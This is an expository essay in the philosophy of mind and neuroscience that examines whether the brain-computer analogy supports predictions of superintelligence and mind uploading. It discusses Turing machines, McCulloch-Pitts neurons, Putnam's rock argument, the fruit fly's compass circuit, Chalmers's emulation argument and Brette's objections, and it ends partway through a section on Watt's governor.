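# Whether the brain-as-computer analogy supports predictions of superintelligence and mind uploading

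## The analogy and the three predictions drawn from it

The brain-computer analogy is the idea that a brain does the same kind of thing as a computer when it receives signals from the senses, transforms them according to rules, and sends other signals to the muscles. The analogy is about as old as the electronic computer. Neuroscientists and psychologists have mostly used it to explain how perception, memory or movement works. A smaller group of writers has used it to predict the future of minds, and three of those predictions are widely known.

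One prediction is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The argument is roughly that the brain is a computer weighing about 1.4 kg, and human intelligence is what it produces when it runs. Its parts are slow compared with a chip's. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to model whole brains, reports that nerve cells in the human cortex typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second at baseline, while an ordinary chip switches billions of times a second. If thinking is computation, engineers should be able to run it on faster parts and on more of them, and nothing would inherently limit it to the human level.

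Mind uploading means building a working model of a particular person's brain that is meant to be, or to continue, that person. People can move programs and files from an old laptop to a new one, and the programs run as before. If the mind is to the brain what programs and stored data are to a laptop, as the analogy suggests, then a good enough scan of the brain should allow the same transfer.

The third forecast is merger, in which human brains and artificial systems are joined so closely that they think as one. Two computers can share work if they have a connection and a common data format, so if the brain is a computer, it should be able to join the network. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a 2019 proposal for linking brains to remote computing services, describes the brain in these terms, as an "information storage and processing system". Merger is also part of the best-known version of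 the Singularity, a predicted period in which machine intelligence improves so fast that it transforms human life. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the Singularity around 2045, predicts that humans will merge with the machines.

All of this depends on what "computation" means. Here it means the step-by-step transformation of inputs into outputs by rules that one can state without mentioning the material that carries them out. Logicians made the core of this idea precise before anyone had built an electronic computer.

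### Algorithms, Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

An algorithm, such as long division, is a recipe that leads to an answer without requiring judgement. Logicians in the 1930s spoke of an "effective method", and Jack Copeland gives four conditions for it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*. The instructions are exact and finite in number. They produce the result after finitely many steps if followed without error. A person could follow them with only pencil and paper. Following them takes no insight or ingenuity.

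In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing set out to show that no step-by-step method can tell whether any given formula of logic is provable. He needed to make the loose idea of a method exact, so he described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine. It has a tape of squares, each either blank or holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a finite table of rules determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

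One very small machine adds one to a number. A row of three strokes stands for three, and the head starts on the leftmost stroke. The machine has two rules. If the square under the head holds a stroke, the head moves one square to the right. If the square is blank, the head writes a stroke and the machine stops. The head passes over the three strokes and fills the first blank, leaving four strokes. Machines with longer tables of rules can do long division or check a proof. Turing also described a universal machine, which takes another machine's table of rules as part of its input and does whatever that machine would do. It became the blueprint for the programmable machine, whose behaviour people can change by giving it new instructions.

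The American logician Alonzo Church had reached the same negative result a few months earlier, using a definition of "method" that looked nothing like Turing's but covered exactly the same mathematical functions. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever an effective method can calculate. Few logicians doubt it, largely because every later attempt to define an effective method exactly has arrived at the same set of functions.

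In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did sums by rule, and the Church-Turing thesis concerns what such a person could work out given unlimited time and paper. It sets no limit on what other physical things can do. There are functions that no Turing machine can compute, such as the one whose value is 1 if a given Turing machine eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. A Turing machine could simulate an organ exactly if a full description of the organ required only computable functions, but not if it required functions like this one. Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regards it as an open question which kind of function a completed neuroscience will need, and complains that many philosophers have written as though Turing had settled it.

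### The neuron as a logic gate

Turing's 1936 machine modelled a clerk doing a sum. According to *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts turned the machine into a model of cognition in 1943.

They started with the neuron, or nerve cell. A neuron collects signals from other cells and, when the excitation is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre called the axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions where one cell passes a signal to another. Physiologists had recently found that the pulse is all-or-none, meaning that a cell either fires fully or does not fire. A cell's firing therefore resembles a statement in logic, which is either true or false.

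McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modeled the neuron using five assumptions. Firing is all-or-none. A fixed number of synapses, the threshold, must be active at nearly the same moment to make the cell fire. The only significant delay is at the synapse. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the cell from firing. The wiring between cells never changes.

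Suppose a cell C receives one ordinary synapse from cell A and one from cell B, and has a threshold of 2, meaning that it needs at least two active synapses to fire. If time is counted in steps of one synaptic delay, C fires at a given step exactly when A and B both fired at the step before.

| A fires | B fires | Active synapses on C | C fires one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | no |
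| yes | no | 1 | no |
| no | yes | 1 | no |
| yes | yes | 2 | yes |

This is the logical operation AND. If the threshold is lowered to 1, the same cell performs OR. If B's synapse is then made inhibitory, C fires for "A and not B". Such cells can be chained into a net for any logical condition on a finite stretch of past inputs, except one that requires the net to fire when it has received no input.

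McCulloch and Pitts applied the method to an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays longer. In their net, a "heat" cell fires if the warmth receptor was active one step ago, or if the cold receptor was active three steps ago but silent two steps ago. A "cold" cell fires if the cold receptor was active at both of the last two steps. A cold touch that lasts one step therefore sets off the heat cell three steps later and never sets off the cold cell.

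Ideas about the brain soon influenced computer design too. John von Neumann borrowed McCulloch and Pitts's notation for the circuits in a 1945 paper, which *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* describes as the first on the design of an electronic general-purpose digital computer. Some of the likeness between brains and computers was there from the start because computer designers were reading about brains.

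Real nervous systems learn, so their connections change. McCulloch and Pitts argued that one can always replace a changing net with a fictitious one that has fixed connections and gives the same results, but they added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They did not treat a match in behaviour as evidence of a match in mechanism, a caution their successors sometimes forgot.

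### How many neurons and synapses

The usual estimate for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. Roughly 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that takes up a tenth of its volume, and about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. The total is uncertain. It comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that four brains can place the male average only somewhere between 73 and 99 billion, at 95% confidence. A second team used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and got a range of 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group made that second count, still defends the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He answers the criticism by stressing how hard post-mortem work on human brains is, and recommends caution in using any such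 estimate.

The neuron count is known to within a factor of two, but the synapse count is much less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues give 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses for the whole brain. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) found published figures from 1,000 to about 30,000 synapses per neuron. He multiplies the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron, then halves the product because each synapse joins two cells and would otherwise be counted twice. With 86 billion neurons, the total is between 43 trillion and about 1,300 trillion. The lower figure is almost certainly an underestimate, because the best estimate for the neocortex alone, the brain's folded outer sheet, is 164 trillion.

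A connectome is a map of a nervous system's cells and the synapses between them. Biologists published the first in 1986, for a worm with 302 neurons. Nobody has one for a human brain, and the largest piece imaged finely enough to show synapses measures about one cubic millimetre.

### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish two ways a computer model of a brain could behave correctly. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, whether or not it works internally as the system does. An emulation reproduces the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causes at a stated level of detail.

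Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and may imitate the writer's style and opinions well enough to fool a friend, but it is still only a simulation. A diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it, and a great many different brains could have written the same pages, so the text isn't enough to determine which one did. If asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, the model will most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

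The phrase "at a stated level of detail" matters in that definition because models with different amounts of detail could count as emulations. One might track only which neurons fire and when, while another might track the chemistry of every synapse. Calling a model an emulation does not establish its accuracy, which is measured by how closely its predictions match recordings from the living brain.

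### Four claims that often travel together

"The brain is a computer" can mean several things, and people who argue for or against it often slide from one to another. Four claims need separate labels:

- (a) A computer could simulate the brain.
- (b) The brain itself computes.
- (c) Some level of description coarser than molecules fixes everything the brain does.
- (d) That level fixes consciousness and personal identity too.

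Claim (a) does not imply claim (b). Forecasters simulate storms on computers every day without concluding that the storms are computing anything. Someone who asserts (b) must therefore explain what distinguishes computing systems from other systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) starts with this problem of why a calculator computes and a raindrop does not. Part of the dispute over (b) is about how to use the word "computer". The Church-Turing thesis does not help the case for (b). Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examined the main arguments from the thesis to the view that inner computations explain mental capacities, and found them unsound. Piccinini treats that view as an empirical hypothesis, to be judged on evidence about minds and brains.

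Claim (c) is about how much physical detail can be left out. For a pocket calculator, nearly all of it can, because a diagram of the logic gates determines every answer, and the positions of the atoms make no difference as long as the gates work. The McCulloch-Pitts neuron rests on the assumption that brains are similar, with thresholds and wiring in place of gates. That assumption could be false even if (a) and (b) were both true. A brain might compute, and a computer might be able to simulate it molecule by molecule, yet some of the brain's work might depend on processes that no list of neurons and synapses captures. Zanichelli and colleagues list candidates including hormones, the glial cells that surround neurons, the proteins at each synapse and the diffusion of signalling molecules. They describe the question of which details are necessary as central and unresolved.

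Claim (d) goes beyond behaviour. Even if a model built at the level named in (c) produced every remark and movement that a particular person's brain produces, one could still ask whether the model felt anything, and whether it was that person or somebody new. The American philosopher John Searle (2002) thought it obvious that a computer could simulate the operations of the brain. He thought it equally obvious that running a program does not by itself guarantee any mental contents, since a person could carry out every step of a program for understanding Chinese without understanding a word of it. Searle based the first view on Church's thesis, an inference that Copeland rejects, but the second view does not depend on the first.

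## The view that brains compute and that the predictions follow

People who hold that the brain literally is a computer usually use "computer" as computer scientists do. Richmond (2022), in *How Computation Explains*, picks Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap to represent them in a debate that recurs in neuroscience every few years. Richards and Lillicrap define a computer as any physical machinery that could in theory compute every computable function, meaning every function whose values an algorithm can work out. It need not be electronic. Computer scientists already talk about DNA computers and quantum computers, which work very differently from laptops, and they don't mean it as a metaphor. "In theory" here means ignoring limits of time, memory and energy, which laptops have too.

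The word "every" also matters, because it makes a computer in this sense general-purpose. A thrown ball can only trace its own path. That path is a parabola, which is a computable function, so if computing one function were enough, the ball would be a computer, and so would almost everything else.

Three arguments support the claim that brains qualify as computers. First, the brain is a physical system, which almost no neuroscientist doubts. Second, a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program that a digital computer can run, given enough time. Turing started from a similar idea, a clerk following rules. Third, mathematicians have proved that artificial neural networks, which are programs built from many simple units loosely modelled on neurons, can compute any computable function. Real neural circuits can presumably do at least as much.

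The pencil-and-paper argument is hard to fault and satisfies the definition, though strictly the universal machine in it is a person plus an unlimited supply of paper. The argument from artificial networks is weaker than it looks. In the best-known proof, which Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag published in 1995, the network stores its whole working memory in the digits of a few units' activity levels, so those levels must be exact to an unlimited number of digits. Real neurons are far too noisy for that precision.

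The view that brains compute does not imply that they work like laptops. Many people use "computer" to mean a man-made device with a central processor that carries out stored instructions one after another. Brains are not computers in that sense, as Richards and Lillicrap agree, and they conclude that the dispute is about words. The neuroscientist Romain Brette disagrees because he thinks brains lack essential attributes of computers. Richmond thinks neuroscience has little to gain from settling whether brains are computers, since the useful question is whether computational tools help model what goes on in the brain.

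### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that practically everything computes, which would make it pointless to say that brains do. His argument uses finite-state automata, which are roughly Turing machines without the tape. A table gives the automaton's next state for each combination of current state and input. According to Shagrir's *Computation Implementation Cognition*, Putnam concluded that every ordinary open physical system realizes every such automaton.

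The argument depends on how the rock's states are labelled. Suppose an automaton runs through the states A, B, A, B. Heat, light and gravity from outside keep changing a rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Call its states in four successive minutes r1, r2, r3 and r4. If "A" means "r1 or r3" and "B" means "r2 or r4", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. The same labelling method works for any finite sequence of states, including the one a brain goes through when a person recognises a face.

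Searle similarly claimed in 1992 that, on this way of thinking, the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor. Schweizer extends the list to buckets of water and microwave ovens. Requiring a computer to be general-purpose doesn't remove the difficulty. A real laptop has finite memory and is therefore a very large finite-state automaton, so if Putnam is right, the rock is running everything the laptop could run.

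The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the rock does not implement the automaton because it matches only one run. An automaton's table also covers what would have happened on other inputs. Someone who enters 2 + 3 on a calculator gets 5, and would have got 9 by entering 4 + 5. Putnam's labels cover what r1 led to on the day, but not what it would have led to on a different input.

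Chalmers saw that this requirement is not quite enough. Someone could attach a clock and a dial to the rock and choose labels that also cover runs that never took place. He therefore required the states to have parts. A computer's memory consists of many separate bits, and the state of each bit depends on the earlier states of particular others. A system implements the computation only if it has separate physical parts that match these bits one by one and affect one another in the same pattern. Even 100 on-off parts have about 10^30 joint states, and a rock has no realistic chance of moving on correctly from every one of them by accident.

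The forum post *Caio Petroncini's Shortform* identifies a different fault in the rock argument. Engineers fix which voltages count as 0 and 1 before a chip runs anything, and the assignment stays the same for every program. But nobody can label the rock's states until the run is over, because the labels depend on already knowing what the automaton did, so all the computing is in the labels.

On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism with the function of transforming a physical variable according to a rule. The rule must refer only to differences between the variable's values, not to what the variable is made of. Rocks and walls don't compute because they have no functions in the sense that hearts and calculators do. A stomach has a function, but it doesn't compute either, because digestion depends on the chemistry of food and couldn't be carried out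 in voltages. Neurons are a better candidate because their downstream effects seem to depend mostly on the rate and timing of their pulses, which another medium could in principle reproduce. The account still needs an explanation of where biological functions come from, which philosophers continue to debate.

These replies preserve the claim that some things compute and others don't, but they do not always settle which computation a thing performs. Shagrir raises this objection to Chalmers's theory, arguing that one system can implement several automata at the same time. Suppose a gate has three signal levels and gives a high output when both inputs are high, a low output when both are low, and a medium output otherwise. If "high" counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the gate performs AND. If "low" counts as 0 and everything else as 1, the same gate performs OR. Both readings pass Chalmers's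 test because both hold for every possible input. This is not a problem for a neuroscientist who wants to know how a circuit works. It is more of a problem for anyone who thinks that a system has a mind because it performs a certain computation, since one brain might then have several minds.

Mark Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) challenges the same people. He argues for a weaker version of Putnam's conclusion, that over a finite period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton running a given program. He asks, in effect, how states that a robot never enters could make a difference to its experience if that experience depends on what actually happens inside it. Chalmers's requirement seems right about what it takes to run a program, but whether it is also right for consciousness is a separate dispute.

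### The compass in a fly's brain

An experimenter can test whether a piece of brain meets Chalmers's requirement by pushing it into a state it would not otherwise have entered and checking whether it then changes as the proposed computation requires. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, which keeps track of the direction it is facing, even in the dark.

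The fly's brain has a doughnut-shaped structure near its middle. Cells called compass neurons divide this ring into wedges, and at any moment the active ones form a single patch, or "bump". In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) held flies by the head under a microscope and let them fly inside a ring of lights showing a scene that rotated as the fly tried to turn. The compass neurons carried a protein that glows when a cell is active. The bump followed the fly's heading around the ring of neurons and remained when the lights went out.

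Theorists had worked out decades earlier, mainly with rats in mind, how a circuit could do this. They called it a ring attractor. The cells form a ring according to the heading each one prefers. Cells with similar preferences excite one another, and every cell inhibits those further away. The active patch then keeps itself going and keeps the rest of the ring quiet. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, write the circuit like this, with slightly simplified notation:

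$$\tau \frac{dh_j}{dt} = -h_j + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\left[J_I + J_E\cos(\theta_j-\theta_k) + v\,\sin(\theta_j-\theta_k)\right]\phi(h_k) + c$$

Each of the *N* cells responds most strongly to one heading, which is θ_j for cell *j*. The cell's total input, *h_j*, decays at a speed set by τ unless renewed. Its output, φ(*h*), is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. *J_E* sets the strength of the part of the wiring that depends on how similar two cells' headings are, *J_I* is a negative number that damps all cells alike, and *c* is a constant background drive. When the fly turns at speed *v*, the sine term excites the cells just ahead of the bump and inhibits those just behind it, so the bump slides, at a rate proportional to *v* if the ring is well tuned. The circuit then integrates turning speed, adding it up over time, and the running total is the heading. One can state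 this rule without mentioning flies or neurons.

Kim and colleagues then made the compass neurons sensitive to light and used a laser to switch on a chosen spot of the ring. A new bump formed there, and the old one faded away. When they turned the laser off, the new bump settled at the strength of a natural one and either stayed put for several seconds or drifted slowly. In a simpler design, where the strongest cells silence all the others, the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear somewhere distant, but it didn't. Vivek Jayaraman, whose laboratory ran the experiments, called this "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor" in the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017).

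Kim and colleagues also used the laser to test two versions of the theory. In one, each cell excites only its near neighbours. In the other, excitation and inhibition spread around the whole ring in a cosine pattern. Both explain why there is only one bump and why it persists in the dark. But the cosine version predicts that a more distant jump needs a stronger push, while the local version predicts no difference. The laser power needed for jumps of 90 and 180 degrees did not differ significantly, which favours local excitation.

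Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, found the wiring that slides the bump in a second set of cells, often called shift neurons. Compass neurons send their signal to another structure, the protocerebral bridge. Shift neurons pick it up there and carry it back to the ring, but one step to the side. Those from the left half of the bridge connect one step clockwise, and those from the right half one step counterclockwise. If a left turn excites the left half more strongly, the bump moves clockwise around the ring, which is the correct adjustment for the fly's counterclockwise turn.

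Most of the predictions drawn from this anatomy held. Shift neurons on the two sides preferred opposite turns. Their activity ran ahead of the compass bump in the ring, by about 21 degrees on the fastest turns, although the increase in this lead with speed was no longer statistically significant when the team swapped the two fluorescent markers. When the researchers blocked the shift neurons' output, the compass neurons' activity changed, as the model required. The researchers had not predicted that, in the bridge, the shift neurons' activity would lag about one segment behind the compass neurons' during fast turns. This lag may arise simply because neurons take time to respond. *The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring Attractor*, a later electron microscopy study, confirmed the core components and also found recurrent connections that nobody had predicted.

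The fly also uses the result to steer. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025) chemically stimulated shift neurons while flies walked in a roughly straight line. The bump jumped as if the fly had turned, and the fly then typically turned in the direction that would cancel the false turn. In 40% of trials, this brought the bump back to where it had started.

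This is good evidence for claim (b), that the brain itself computes, at least in one circuit. The circuit mostly does what the model predicts in states that it would never have entered on its own, and no one could run this kind of test on Putnam's rock.

The compass does not clearly support claim (c), that a description coarser than molecules is enough. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) built a model of the compass from 155 neurons in a fly connectome and ran it with 400 different settings for quantities that a connectome leaves out, such as the overall strength of excitation. The model held a bump in 42% of the settings with the real wiring and in none with thoroughly rewired versions of the circuit. So the wiring matters a great deal, but the model also needs suitable values for those quantities.

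Noorman and colleagues show mathematically why the settings have to be precise. With most values of *J_E*, the bump in a small ring can rest in only a few positions, and it drifts to the nearest one whenever the fly stops turning. Only a few exact values let it rest anywhere, and for a ring of six cells these are 12, 4 and 2.4. Real flies seem to avoid this drift somehow, since the bump in several of the flies they recorded stayed where it was during pauses and showed no preferred positions.

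Researchers can sometimes recover the missing numbers. *From Synapses to Dynamics* describes a method that estimates them for each cell type rather than each neuron, and gets a working compass from the raw connectome with little tuning. That is encouraging for (c), although the method requires knowing in advance what the circuit is supposed to do. The maps themselves are also not fully reliable. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compared nine versions of this circuit from four flies, and found that differences in how people had reconstructed the wiring from the images could stop a trained model from working.

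### What universality leaves open

The fly's compass plainly computes, but it isn't a computer by the definition at the start, because it only integrates turning speed. The neuroscientific evidence for (b) comes from special-purpose circuits like this one, and it would be just as strong even if no brain could run an arbitrary program.

The opposite mistake, which has more serious consequences, is to infer that a program can capture whatever the brain does because the brain can compute anything. Universality means only that, for every computable function, there is some way of getting the brain to compute it. Running a brain on a computer requires that everything the brain does that matters is computable, or close enough to something computable. A Turing machine with a magic box that always correctly determines whether a given program will ever stop could compute every computable function.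 It would count as a computer by the definition, but no ordinary program could reproduce its behaviour.

A person doing long division by hand is running a program. We can use the program to predict which digits she will write, but not how she recognises a badly written 7 or when she will get bored and stop. We can't infer from her ability to follow any list of instructions whether the rest of what her brain does comes down to following one.

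The work on artificial networks has the same gap. In another 1995 paper, Siegelmann described networks whose connection strengths are real numbers with infinitely many digits. These networks can compute functions that no Turing machine can. Real synapses are far too noisy to store infinitely many digits, so this is a poor reason to think that brains outdo computers. But because such networks are possible in theory, arguing that brains can do at least what artificial networks can do does not by itself rule out that brains do more.

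There are better reasons for thinking that the maximum holds. Nobody has shown a brain solving a problem that provably no algorithm can solve. Neurons are also noisy, and if a neuron's response varies a little each time, a model whose error is smaller than that variation omits nothing the rest of the brain could have relied on. Finally, the known laws of physics seem to allow computers to approximate the behavior of matter to any desired accuracy. These arguments depend on physics and biology rather than on the definition of a computer. Chalmers's argument for human-level AI relies on the same kind of consideration.

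### The emulation argument

*The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), which introduced many philosophers to the subject, argues from brain emulation that, "absent defeaters", there will be artificial intelligence at least as capable as an average human "before long". For Chalmers's purposes, an emulation needs only enough internal detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries, and a defeater is anything that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research.

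| Premise | Which of claims (a) to (d) it needs | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| (i) The human brain is a machine | None | Lucas; people who think a non-physical mind acts on the brain |
| (ii) Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it | (a) if the emulation runs on a computer; (c) to make the date plausible | Dreyfus and Penrose |
| (iii) If people emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence | None, if behaviour is the test; part of (d), if a mind is | Searle and Block |

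The conclusion is that, absent defeaters, there will be artificial intelligence of human level before long.

In premise (i), "machine" means only a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Hearts and kidneys are machines in this sense, and Chalmers sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. The premise is much weaker than (b), since a kidney needn't compute anything to be a machine. Rejecting it would require something like Descartes's view that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this strong kind, though he does not call the question settled.

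John Lucas, a British philosopher, objected in 1961 on the basis of Gödel's theorem. Any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic has a true statement that it cannot prove, and Lucas thought that a human could always see that the statement is true. The usual answer is that a human can see this only by knowing that the system is consistent, and people cannot reliably tell whether a complicated system is consistent, let alone whether they themselves are.

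The argument depends mostly on premise (ii). Chalmers supports it by claiming that we can simulate microphysical processes, and therefore any machine made of them, as closely as we like. If that is right, it establishes (a), but only in principle. A human brain contains something like 10^26 atoms, and on an ordinary computer the computation needed for an exact quantum simulation grows exponentially with the number of particles. Nobody expects ever to emulate a brain that way. The phrase "before long" is believable only if claim (c) is true and most of the physical detail doesn't matter.

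Chalmers also supports this premise by pointing to the general progress of science, in which people keep understanding more biological machines and simulating them better, with no limit in sight. This is a fair argument, but it doesn't show how much detail an emulation will need, and the date depends mostly on that. Even for the fly's compass, where researchers had the wiring diagram, the theory and the recordings, they still had to find the missing numbers by fitting. Chalmers himself thought that most neuroscientists considered Kurzweil's emulation-based dates too optimistic. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put its chances before 2100 at somewhat better than even.

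Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, and Roger Penrose, a British physicist, deny that any computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers answers that artificial intelligence doesn't have to be computational. Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that these processes are physical. If so, engineers could in principle build a device that uses them. Dreyfus rejected the picture of the brain as a system that follows rules for handling symbols, but his objection doesn't rule out machines built more like networks of neurons.

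With this reply, Chalmers can defend the prediction of human-level AI without relying on the computer analogy. He still needs the analogy for mind uploading in its usual form, in which the copy runs on a computer. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a copy in which computational elements perfectly reproduce the inputs and outputs of every neuron and of any other parts of the brain that turn out to matter. He grants that no algorithm could produce such a copy if even one neuron's behaviour were impossible to simulate computationally, but for that discussion he simply assumes that the copy is possible.

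Searle and the American philosopher Ned Block object to premise (iii), holding that a system could match everything a person does and still lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers avoids this objection by stipulating that "intelligence" refers only to behaviour and dispositions to behave. A system that produces the outputs of a brilliant chemist will change chemistry whether or not it has any experiences. With this stipulation the premise is true almost by definition, since an emulation that reproduces human behaviour will behave as intelligently as a human. The remaining question is how much of that behaviour the emulation must reproduce. One that reproduced a person's habits and small talk but failed at long chains of reasoning would match many patterns of behaviour without being intelligent in the sense the forecast requires.

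The argument therefore never uses (b). It would still work if the brain were a machine but not a computer, provided a computer could simulate it. Chalmers also gives a second argument for human-level AI that doesn't involve copying the brain. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Extending the conclusion beyond human-level AI requires further premises.

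Claim (b) matters again when the prediction concerns the mind itself. Chalmers points out that only some properties survive simulation. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends on how a thing's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. If thinking is computing, a good enough simulation of a thinking brain really thinks. Chalmers believes that consciousness survives in the same way. He bases this on a thought experiment in which tiny devices learn to imitate neurons and replace them one by one. He is much less sure that the person survives, because a perfect twin would share all of someone's organization and still be somebody else. He says he would therefore hesitate to let anyone destroy his brain to make the copy.

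## The view that brains are not computers

Richards and Lillicrap call a thing a computer if it could in theory compute every computable function. Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, objects to the words "in theory". He imagines an unlimited pile of electronic components. For any computable function, someone could in theory wire some of them into a circuit that computes it, but the pile is not a computer. It would become one only if somebody added machinery that builds the right circuit from a user's instructions. For Brette, a computer is something people can program, and a program is a set of explicit instructions that fixes in advance what the computer will do.

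McCulloch and Pitts's nets have the same problem as the pile. They can perform any logical operation if somebody chooses the right connections, but nobody chooses a brain's connections. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who mapped the body's parts onto the cortex, thought the brain was literally a computer, but he also thought a separate mind programmed it, which few neuroscientists would accept today.

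In an excerpt from his 2026 book *The Brain, In Theory*, Brette rejects the claim that evolution programs the brain. He argues that the genome contains no map of synaptic strengths, and that programming means writing instructions with a goal in view, whereas natural selection works on random changes. In the abstract of a talk, *Brains beyond computers*, he finds it ironic that a science which expelled God from the study of the mind still treats the brain as an artefact that someone made for a purpose. He also rejects the idea that the brain programs itself by learning. He argues that synapses change according to their own rules, so the changes are not arbitrary, and that a cat, for example, cannot program itself to play chess.

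It is harder to deny that people are programmable than that cats are. Someone who reads the rules of a new card game can play it ten minutes later, which is close to what "programmable" ordinarily means. In 2022 Brette granted that an educated person following a procedure for multiplication is a computer in a literal, trivial sense. In his 2026 book he writes that neither a brain nor a person can be a computer. His earlier position seems more plausible.

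Even if Brette is right about the word "computer", that doesn't refute any of claims (a) to (d). A basic pocket calculator computes, even though nobody can program it. Brette argues separately against (b), the claim that the brain itself computes.

### Physical laws and algorithms

An algorithm is a sequence of steps. The planets obey laws, but they don't carry out steps, and Brette thinks the same is true of neurons. His example is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse in a squid's axon. The main one is

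$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{Na}m^3h(V-E_{Na}) - g_K n^4(V-E_K) - g_L(V-E_L)$$

*V* is the voltage across the cell's membrane, *C* is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and *I* is any current the experimenter injects. The other three terms are the currents of sodium, potassium and everything else that leaks through. Each current depends on the gap between *V* and the voltage *E* at which that current would stop. The *g*s are the maximum conductances, while *m*, *h* and *n* are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on *V* and describe how far the channels in the membrane are open. If *V* rises far enough, sodium channels open and raise it further, and this runaway rise produces the pulse. Potassium channels open more slowly and help bring the voltage back down.

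All the variables in these equations change continuously and simultaneously. A computer solves the equations in small time steps. It calculates how fast *V* is changing, holds that rate constant for, say, a hundredth of a millisecond, updates *V* and repeats. Simulating one second of activity this way takes 100,000 steps. The membrane doesn't do this arithmetic, so Brette calls the equations a model and denies that they are an algorithm.

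In a blog post, *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette compares a row of dominoes with a tent. Pushing the first domino makes the rest fall one after another, which one might call an algorithm. Pushing the tent makes the poles and fabric all shift together. Physics can describe the tent's response exactly, but the response contains no sequence of instructions. Brette thinks a brain is more like the tent.

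None of this counts against (a), since Brette agrees that an algorithm can simulate the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. His argument would defeat (b) if computation required separate steps. But then the fly's compass wouldn't compute either, because its equation is also continuous, which seems wrong for a circuit that keeps a running total of the fly's turns. Engineers in the 1930s built machines that added up quantities in much the same way, using smoothly turning wheels and discs, and called them analog computers. It seems better to let "step-by-step" include continuous change, as long as the rule doesn't depend on the material. Brette's argument would then defeat only the view that brains compute the way digital machines do.

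### Watt's governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that cognition might not be computation, using part of a steam engine as his main example. A steam engine driving a mill should run at a constant speed even when its load changes. One could design a controller that repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with the target, calculates a correction and adjusts the throttle.

James Watt's governor controls a steam engine's speed continuously rather than through a sequence of steps. *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind* (Eliasmith, 1997) describes how the engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the throttle. When it slows, they drop and the throttle opens. The angle of the arms and the speed of the engine affect each other at every moment. Van Gelder claimed that the angle does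 not even represent the speed, and suggested that minds are more like this device than like a Turing machine.

Some of the best evidence for his approach comes from finger movements. A person who wags both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speeds up will at some point slip into moving them in mirror image. Scott Kelso and his colleagues explained this with one equation:

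$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = -a\sin\varphi - 2b\sin 2\varphi$$

Here φ is the phase difference between the fingers, 0° for mirror movement and 180° for parallel movement, and the ratio *b*/*a* falls as the fingers speed up. Small disturbances to the parallel movement die away while *b*/*a* is above 1/4, but below 1/4 they grow and φ shifts to 0°. Mirror movement is stable at every speed, so slowing down doesn't by itself restore the parallel movement. The equation describes this behavior without including any symbols for the brain to manipulate.

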